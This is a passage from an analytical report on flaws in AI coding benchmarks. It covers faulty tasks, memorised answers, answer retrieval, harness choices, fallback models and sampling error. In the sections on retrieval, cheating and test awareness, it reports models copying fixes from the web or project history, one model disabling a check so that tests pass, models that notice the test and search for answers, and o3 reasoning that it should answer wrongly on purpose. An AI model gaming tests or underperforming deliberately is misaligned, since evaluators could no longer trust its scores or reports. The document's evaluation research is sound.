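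*PAIChecker* (2026) found that the reference solution itself may be poor, a fault missing from OpenAI's list. In 30 Verified tasks, the merged change introduced new bugs or was incomplete, and the project had to make a further change. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an AI auditor over 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of them. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks.

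OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks from scratch instead of adapting old code changes. This would remove some faults, but probably not all. DeepSWE's designers wrote their own prompts, but *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 as underspecified.

| Audit | Tasks examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks in Verified | Serious faults of any kind | 59.4% |
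| *PAIChecker* | All 500 in Verified | Merged change does not match the issue | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 in Verified | Overly strict tests | 23% |
| Yu and colleagues | All 500 in Verified | Tests they could strengthen | 50.2% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 public tasks in Pro | Broken tasks | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731 public tasks in Pro | Overly strict tests | 35% |
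| Dan and colleagues | 731 public tasks in Pro | Tasks repaired or discarded | 66% |
| *TestJack* | 113 tasks in DeepSWE | Underspecified prompts | 25.7% |

The shares differ mainly because the auditors counted different things. Scale AI's 66%, for example, includes 228 tasks with repairs to the grading setup or the environment, such as fixing a script that ran a whole project's tests when only a few mattered. Many of those tasks would have graded most solutions correctly without the repairs.

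### Broken or just hard?

The top ten agents all failed the same 51 Verified tasks, and Liu and colleagues doubt that faults in the tasks explain this. Before any of these agents existed, annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer. They estimated over an hour for a third of the 51, and under 15 minutes for about half of the tasks that all ten agents solved. If the agents failed only because the tasks were broken, the annotators should not have expected the unsolved tasks to take longer.

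Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest the opposite. Their judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 had resolved. At every level of difficulty, agents' success rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks than on the others. Both findings could be right, because a larger change has more unstated details for the tests to check. The tasks were still possible to pass, since Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 in September and so must have passed at least 36 of those 51.

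### Do the rankings survive?

These faults affect some models' scores more than others. With the looser tests, 28 of the top 30 entries on Verified would change rank, by up to ten places. With the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues, all 30 changed rank. These changes are less serious than they sound, because neighbouring entries were already too close to separate and almost any correction would have reordered them.

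More importantly, the correction is uneven. Loosening the tests would add 33 solved tasks to some entries' totals and 60 to others', a difference of 5.4 percentage points, when only 8.8 points separate first place from thirtieth. Faulty tasks could therefore easily account for a lead of two or three points on Verified, but almost certainly not for a lead of 20 points, at least if neither model had seen the answers.

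Repairing the tasks does not make scores precise enough to rank similar models, either. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9%. They tied on 591 of the tasks, and the entire difference came from the other 51, where Astra resolved 46 and Gemini resolved 30. Scale AI had selected those 51 largely because models failed them, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference on ordinary work.

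### Who checks the benchmarks?

OpenAI sells models that compete on these leaderboards, so it has a stake in which tests people trust. That could matter, for example, in the February audit, which covered only tasks that o3 struggled with. The audit would have missed a faulty task that o3 passed and a rival's model failed.

There is still good evidence that the faults are real. Wang and colleagues' auditor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, flagged both the Pylint and SymPy tasks without having seen OpenAI's post. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped Pro by July after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Scale AI had strong reason to defend its own benchmark, but it changed far more of it than OpenAI had called broken.

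OpenAI published its findings but not its labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders still can't check its verdicts task by task. The missing labels limited *One to More, More to One* (2026), which made a cleaner version of Pro by removing only tasks with published evidence against them. Of the 113 tasks it removed, only one came from OpenAI's audit.

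Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to limit leaks, and how uncertain the score is. They would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. This seems reasonable, since readers could have learned much of what they needed to know about Verified and Pro from that separate score alone. Publishing the list of unstated details is riskier, because it could end up in training data and make the next round of scores less trustworthy.

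*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways in which one type of benchmark audit can fail unnoticed. Its authors introduced one of these faults themselves while repairing another problem, and they want auditors to publish a history of their own errors alongside their results.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks, where outsiders can check even less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, an internal test, but did not disclose what the tasks were or how anyone had vetted them.

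## Did the model solve the task or find the answer?

A model can pass even a well-made task without solving it, either by recalling the answer from its training data (contamination) or by finding the answer during the run (answer retrieval). The log, which records the agent's commands and their results, usually shows retrieval but rarely shows recall. To detect recall, researchers have to question the model, or change the task and see whether the score drops.

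Occasionally a model's written reasoning suggests that it remembered part of the answer. In one Django task, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had "maybe added" such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2, and then implemented it.

### Getting models to recite the fix

OpenAI followed up by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details from the model it was questioning. A judge model graded each answer by how much task-specific information it added beyond the question. When the grade was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

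OpenAI published one strong example for each model. Gemini's is the most convincing because, when given only the task's identifier, it reproduced the username fix that was merged, not the one Grosse had suggested. Gemini could have done this without training on SWE-bench, since every later copy of Django contains the corrected line.

In GPT-5.2's example, a Django login function queries the database even when it has no username. Given the task's identifier and part of its description, the model produced the two lines that the fix added. But it put them before the step in which Django looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, so the recited fix would lock out users who log in that way.

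Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and some code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But those were lines that the fix deleted, so any agent attempting the task could read them in the copy of Astropy it received, which predated the fix. The model picked out the right lines, although GPT-5's question had already described the change.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce, so its conclusion that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure in training goes further than its examples. (On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete fix.)

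In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models each task description piece by piece, without any code. Human experts then checked the answers for details that the models could not have taken from the prompt. Every model tested produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled code from the fix or specifics of the tests on more than 18%.

The lower figure is more informative because the 65% includes tasks on which the model only named the right file or function. Models can often guess those. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding by Liang and colleagues that models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on projects outside it.

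*Cross-Context Verification* proposes a different check, giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. Its solutions should vary more if it works out the answer each time than if it remembers it. That seems reasonable for long solutions, but programmers working independently would also write the same code for most two-line fixes. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares passing solutions with the original programmers' changes and finds that they differ too much to be word-for-word copies. Its designers accept that this doesn't rule out contamination, since a model may remember the idea of a fix and write its own version.

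### How much does memory add to a score?

Chen, Yang and colleagues also disguised the tasks by rewording the bug reports, renaming each project's files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the part nearest the bug, without changing what the program did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect.

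Disguising a task might simply make it harder, so the researchers repeated the experiment on issues newer than the models. The disguise didn't lower success rates on these issues, although the agents took more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity raised the original scores. However, the newer issues may come from less famous projects, in which case the models knew those projects less well even before the disguise.

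Some of that familiarity is legitimate. An engineer who had worked on Django for ten years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. But a company with private code needs to know how a model performs on an unfamiliar project, and the score on disguised code is the better guide to that.

Models can also learn the hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for this in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. It may have guessed them, since textbook ranges are fairly standard. But according to an AI judge, the model stated unpublished requirements during ordinary work on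 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one.

The same paper cites stronger evidence from Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task so that it contradicted the hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 still followed that rule, and sensible guessing would not explain why.

Small changes to known tasks also lower scores. On 89 tasks from DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed slightly, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so these drops are probably upper limits on how much familiarity with the originals raised the scores.

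The most blatant case involves base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, including their reference solutions and a typo from the original. It could reproduce 96.3% of HumanEval this way, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then recalculates the scores with every leaked task marked wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, and its average over 20 benchmarks drops from first to last among four models. The adjusted scores show how little of the original scores came from unseen problems. They don't estimate ability, because the adjustment assumes that a model could never have solved a problem whose answer it had memorised.

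### If the model looked it up, could it have solved it?

Evidence on answer retrieval can test that assumption, because an evaluator can block a model's access to an answer but cannot remove one it has memorized. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a 2026 audit by Cursor, a coding tool company. "Reward hacking" here means passing a test by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the intended work. An AI auditor read the logs of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, without knowing which had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of deriving it. In 57% of all attempts the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the project's own recorded history.

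Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the tests again.

| Benchmark | Model and reasoning setting | Open | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 81.9% | 77.8% |
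| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks on which it retrieved the fix, only the other 37% of its successes would have remained, and its score on Pro would have been

0.37 × 87.1% ≈ 32%

It actually scored 73%. With open access, the model passed about 637 tasks and had retrieved the fix for about 401 of them. With access restricted, it passed about 534. If its results on all the other tasks stayed the same, it solved about 298 of the 401, or roughly three-quarters, without retrieving the fix. Even if it also solved every task it had failed the first time, which is very unlikely, it must still have solved about half of the 401. So an agent that retrieves an answer may well have been able to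 solve the task without it.

While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds.

The model wasn't necessarily unable to solve the other 114 either. It may have failed some by chance on the second attempt. Others may have had faulty tests that required a detail that appeared in the official fix but not in the task. The 237 may include fixes that the model remembered, since blocking a website doesn't stop it from recalling them.

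Retrieval can make a larger difference. Dan and colleagues report that when Zheng and colleagues' *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), another repair of the same benchmark, blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If blocking had made no difference, chance should have produced roughly equal numbers of each.

Retrieval also changes rankings, because some models do it much more than others. In Cursor's table for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 ranked above nine other setups when access was open and below all nine when it was restricted. When evaluators leave the answers accessible, models that don't look for them are at a disadvantage.

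Cursor has a commercial interest in the results, because Composer 2.5 is its own model and the post recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's. But Composer lost the most on Pro, 20.7 points, so the audit doesn't favor the company. A more serious limitation is that the retrieval rate depends on the setup. Jain notes that attempts became more common when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping, and that Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a fix that removed later history. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open on their repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. The 63% measured for one model in one harness therefore can't be used as a general discount on Pro scores.

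### Where research ends and cheating begins

*ProgramBench* tests whether models can rebuild a program from its behaviour. It first allowed internet access but forbade models to look up the source code. Nine AI judges from three model families then read each log, and a task was flagged if at least five of them found a violation. The share of tasks flagged was 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 1% for GPT-5 mini.

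For the three models with high rates, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the program used. Five judges called this cheating, and four said it was legitimate because the libraries were not the program itself. In another run, it consulted the program's public documentation, which five judges considered legitimate and four considered cheating. The designers decided that they couldn't police such cases reliably, so they cut off internet access.

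CAISI, the AI testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, found far fewer successful cases when it searched its logs in late 2025. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 twice used newer versions of the code to write a fix. CAISI found no successful cases of this kind for Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, o4-mini or DeepSeek's R1-0528. However, o4-mini passed five tasks by fitting its code to the tests, for instance by disabling a check that the bug had triggered. Failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common across CAISI's benchmarks.

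These were older models, and Cursor's results suggest that retrieval has since become more common. Under restricted access, Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on Pro, while Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points.

CAISI's *Background* offers a way around the argument over what counts as cheating. If a model passes in a way the evaluator had not intended, the score measures something else, whether or not the model broke a rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. This leaves the evaluator to decide, before the test, whether reading a library's source code is allowed.

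On version 2.0 of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, an attempt scores zero if the agent found the solution online. Submitters must provide logs for every passing attempt, which an AI judge reads, and they can dispute its judgment.

Terminal-Bench has a separate, harsher penalty for cheating by the submitter. It removes the whole submission if a company alters the benchmark to its advantage or gives its agent information about particular tasks. It had already caught one company, OpenBlock, with encrypted solutions stored inside its agent, and OpenBlock apologised. Another company, QuantFlow, had uploaded the tests with its agent and said this was an accident.

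### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test has reason to suspect that an answer exists somewhere. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports how often models mentioned being tested on a sample of 50 tasks from that benchmark. Claude Fable 5 did so in 49.0% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8, 6.0% for Sonnet 5 and 2.0% for GPT-5.5. In one case, Fable 5 remarked that the task looked like a real change to a public project and checked whether it could get online to look up that change.

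These figures include only awareness that a model expresses. Some developers hide their models' reasoning, so a low figure could mean that a model didn't notice the test or that it noticed in reasoning nobody could see. The signs of awareness also vary. GPT-5.5 once named its settings so that "hidden tests" would accept them, which suggests awareness but isn't a search for the answer.

A model may even mention a test out of habit. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 attempts at biology tasks in which Kimi K3 constantly referred to a "grader", sometimes when there was none. These references look more like a product of training than an accurate reading of the situation.

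Ehrenberg observed that models that were aware of being tested tended to look for an existing solution, but awareness doesn't always change behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models and mainly concerns safety tests, finds that how well models recognise a test can differ substantially from how much they change their behaviour because of it.

Awareness of being tested could also lower a score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

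### What evaluators can do

New tasks temporarily prevent models from relying on memorized answers. A model cannot have trained on an issue reported after its training data was collected, so SWE-rebench and similar projects keep collecting new ones. But the fix becomes public as soon as the maintainers merge it. An agent with internet access can then retrieve it, and later models may train on it. Chen, Yang and colleagues add that the supply of new issues is too small and narrow to represent the full range of real ones.

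Private tasks guard against both problems as long as they stay private, and OpenAI and Cursor both favour them. But outsiders can't check them for the kinds of faults found in Verified and Pro. To test a closed model, an evaluator also normally has to send the tasks to its developer's service and trust the developer not to keep them for training.

The most direct way to stop agents from looking up solutions is to cut off their internet access. *ProgramBench* and Scale AI have both done this, and CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it will now run coding tests fully offline. Real programmers look things up, so an offline score may understate what an agent could do at work. A compromise is to allow access to a short list of approved sites, mainly for installing software. Senior SWE-Bench adopted such a list after Fable 5's results, and cut its default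 leaderboard to the 88 of its 100 tasks on which no agent had successfully exploited a loophole.

The evaluator has to clear the environment itself as well. CAISI once left an answer in a configuration file, and agents found it.

None of this removes what a model learned in training. To address that, evaluators can disguise or alter tasks, or screen out those the model seems to remember, as MirrorCode does for whole programs and as Anthropic did when it reported Opus 4.7's scores. Using altered tasks in a closed environment would address both memory and retrieval, and is probably the best option for a public benchmark. However, someone would have to check every alteration, or the changes would introduce new faulty tests.

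Someone should read the logs whatever the setup. Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, and that a pass or fail doesn't show whether an agent understood a bug or copied the repair. Thousands of long logs are too many to read by hand. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three AI reviewers score each log. The reviewers receive the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating, and CAISI staff checked the successful cases that it reported.

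Reading logs can also reveal differences in how evaluators run the same benchmark. CAISI discovered from other groups' published logs that those groups had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online.

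## How much of a score comes from the setup and from chance?

Internet access is one of many settings that evaluators choose, and different choices can give one model several scores on the same test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has four scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ranging from 81% to 88%.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work. Each task has an instruction in English, a sealed-off computing environment and hidden tests. The agent has to inspect files, run commands and recover from its mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing, security and system administration among the subjects. Version 2.1 has 89 tasks. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis adopted in November 2026, has a harder set of 66, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

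### One model, four scores

OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). Anthropic reported 83.4% for the same model with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and 83% from its own run with mini-SWE-agent. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, got 81% with mini-SWE-agent at the same reasoning setting.

The choice of figures also determines which company is ahead:

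| Model | OpenAI's figures | Figures with mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 81% (Harbor), 83% (Anthropic) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 82.7% |

In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 leads Mythos 5 by 3.7 points. With mini-SWE-agent, Mythos 5 leads by 5 to 7.

Harnesses differ in mundane ways, such as how they wait for commands to finish and whether they retry after an error. Anthropic switched from the Terminus-2 harness for Terminal-Bench because, at a high reasoning setting, it ran out of time 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent. Terminus-2's way of waiting for commands caused the extra timeouts.

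These differences can add up. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores range from 58.0% to 79.8%, and the lowest is for Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The companies behind the higher entries may have tuned their harnesses to this benchmark, so the gap on a buyer's own work could be much smaller.

The harness seemed to make little difference in imec's *Does your harness*, where three harnesses each resolved between 44% and 53% of the coding tasks, but the test was so small that it could easily have missed a real difference. The nine-point gap amounts to two or three tasks, which implies about 20 to 35 tasks in total.

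### What happens when the harness forgets

The largest documented effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made by the ARC Prize Foundation. An agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar puzzle game by playing it without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had completed commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

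OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, a technique called compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while its "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features each developer built for its own model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

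Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress. ARC Prize's *Results* has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, in which OpenAI's best score rises 92 points, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. With the standard harness throughout, the rise was 55 points.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, though on the public games rather than the semi-private ones used for Astra. A score near 100% seems to have required both a better model and a better harness.

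### A common harness or the maker's own?

ARC Prize defends its standard harness on the grounds that giving every developer the same minimal interface makes their models directly comparable. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve its games with that interface. SWE-bench created its "bash only" leaderboard also to make models comparable, because its original leaderboard mixed simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review the results.

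OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that discards the reasoning therefore doesn't measure the models as people use them in those products.

A common harness isn't necessarily neutral. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the main dispute is over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features available for Claude. If so, the two companies' models were not tested under equal conditions, even though the harness was nominally the same.

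Which score to use depends on the decision. A company that plans to use Codex should look for results with Codex, preferably at the settings it will pay for. Someone who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last needs scores for both from the same harness. A government checking for a dangerous ability should probably look at the highest score that any reasonable harness can produce, because a determined user can build that harness too.

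Giving a model more tools can also make a comparison with people unfair. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting and predicting patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

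### More reasoning, usually better scores

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the reasoning setting can matter, and how its effect depends on the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best and worst settings are 45 points apart with the standard harness and about 3 points apart with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that has to work out the game again on every turn needs more reasoning each time. The standard run at maximum effort also cost less than the run with no reasoning ($26,098 compared with $49,791).

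Scores do not always rise with reasoning effort. On the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. Claude Opus 5 scored lower at a higher effort setting on FrontierCode, which tests whether agents can write changes that a project's maintainers would accept. Longer reasoning can use up a time limit or lead a model to overcomplicate a simple change. A small drop may also be due to chance, because the main part of FrontierCode 1.1 has only 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

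Effort settings are hard to match between companies because each developer defines its own labels. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench comparison, for example, used "high" for its own models and "extra high" for GPT-5.5. Some products also have several copies of a model work together. OpenAI reported 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol alone and 91.9% for its "Ultra" mode, which uses multiple copies. For these reasons, Artificial Analysis lists each combination of agent and settings separately instead of publishing one score per model.

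### When a weaker model answers

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, and at its launch in June 2026 it had filters that screened requests for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. Customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal for flagged requests unless they had turned on the same fallback.

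The filters often reacted to ordinary test questions. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Together, the two models scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5.

Evaluators disagreed about how to count such cases. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several approaches:

- Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as Fable 5's. The model came first on its Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests, with 64.9. About 8% of the tasks had gone to Opus 4.8.
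- Vals AI published one score that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall scores were almost identical, at 75.14% and 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th.
- Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. It passed 22.8% of those, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5. Over all tasks, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%.
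- ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests, because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days and the test questions were private.

Fable 5's higher GPQA score includes another model's answers, and its lower score counts refusals as wrong answers, so neither shows how much science the model knows. Scoring the unblocked tasks separately comes closest to measuring the model itself, but it leaves out the subjects that the filters block.

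When the refusal rate is published, readers can at least calculate the largest effect refusals could have had on a score. In its coding index, Artificial Analysis gives blocked attempts zero and scores fallback attempts as normal. If 2% of attempts are blocked, refusals lowered the score by at most 2 points. Similarly, Opus 4.8 finished 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts as the fallback model, so those attempts contributed at most 20.9 points to Fable 5's 84.3%.

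The combined score is a fair guide for buyers if the fallback will be on and their work resembles the benchmark. A security company should expect performance closer to that of Opus 4.8.

### How large is the error from chance?

Even with identical settings, luck affects a score in two ways. The benchmark's designers might have picked slightly easier or harder tasks, and the agent might solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

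The standard error estimates the typical size of this error. If an agent attempts each of *n* tasks once and the share it passes is *p*, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Each task is scored 0 or 1. If the results are independent, the standard error of the average score over *n* tasks is √(p(1 − p)/*n*), where p is the true success rate, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1 and about 4 for the 132 tasks in the current version of FrontierCode. A common rule of thumb allows two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on 66 tasks is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 38% to 62%.

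Evaluators often run each task several times, which helps less than it might seem. Suppose that task *i* has its own probability of success, pᵢ, and that the agent attempts each task *k* times. Then

(standard error)² = variance of pᵢ / n + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nk)

The first term is the error from having only *n* tasks, and the second is the run-to-run noise. Extra attempts increase *k*, which appears only in the second term.

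As an invented example, imagine that an agent always solves 22 of the 66 tasks, never solves another 22, and has an even chance on the rest. Its expected score is 50%, and the errors in percentage points are as follows:

| Attempts per task | Run-to-run noise | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.0 |

Artificial Analysis makes three attempts per task, which gives 198 results on Terminal-Bench. Putting 198 into the simple formula gives an error of 3.6 points, but the real error in this example is 5.4 points. Even the larger figure assumes that the tasks were drawn at random, and few benchmarks choose tasks that way.

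If the question is only how an agent does on these tasks, only run-to-run noise matters. This applies to the two mini-SWE-agent scores for GPT-5.5, since Harbor and Anthropic used the same 89 tasks. If both made five attempts per task, as Anthropic did for its Claude models, the standard error of the difference between their scores was at most 2.6 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's score of 88.0% is 7 points above Harbor's. That gap is harder to explain by chance, although chance would be a more plausible explanation if OpenAI made only one attempt per task.

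Running two models on the same tasks also makes their comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Suppose model A solves 36 of 66 tasks and model B solves 30, a gap of 9 points. If the models had attempted separate sets of 66 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be almost 9 points, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

Now suppose both models attempted the same tasks, and both solved 28 of them and failed another 28. Only the other ten tasks distinguish the models. A alone solved eight of these and B alone solved two, and the standard error of the gap falls to under 5 points. The evidence for A is now much stronger but still not conclusive, since two equally good models would split ten such tasks at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. Liu and colleagues compared adjacent entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in the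 same way.

Readers can make this calculation only if evaluators publish results for each task, not just overall percentages. Pairing the results does not correct for differences between harnesses.

### Do coding benchmarks grade the wrong thing?

Gorinova and colleagues, who all work at the software company Tessl, argue that they do, because developers now use agents within a larger system that divides goals into tasks, assigns the tasks to agents and checks the results. The paper calls this outer layer the "system harness".

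Tessl's version, NS2, begins with a request for a new feature. One agent splits the request into smaller issues, other agents write the code in separate sessions, and others review and test it. The system also checks automatically for problems such as poor style or untested code. A benchmark normally tests only one agent on one task and publishes the result under the model's name.

The first of the paper's three complaints is that benchmarks credit the model with the work of the whole system. The paper proposes that leaderboards require the exact versions of the model, harness, environment and tasks, and at least one extra run in which something other than the model changes. The Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 results support this complaint well. But the paper goes too far when it argues that comparing two models' scores means comparing two systems, not two models. If the harness and settings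 are the same, most of a large difference probably comes from the models.

The second complaint is that benchmarks judge a solution by how closely it matches a single reference solution. This is only partly true of SWE-bench, which grades by tests, though some are as strict as the one in the Pylint task. Gorinova and colleagues propose testing behaviour in ways that accept many designs. They also want graders to check general rules, such as reusing existing functions instead of duplicating them.

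Finally, a single score doesn't show which part of a system failed. A run can take hours and fail without showing the developer whether to change the instructions, the tools or the model. The paper recommends testing each component separately as well as the whole system, as programmers do with ordinary software.

The obvious objection to extra measurements is their cost, but the paper argues that developers already waste effort when they credit an improvement to the wrong component, and that even one extra measurement would help. A harder problem is that a harness's effectiveness depends on how well it fits the model, as Fan and colleagues found in a study the paper cites. A component that tests well alone may therefore do badly in another combination. Component scores could help developers find faults, but they would not reliably predict how a new system will perform.

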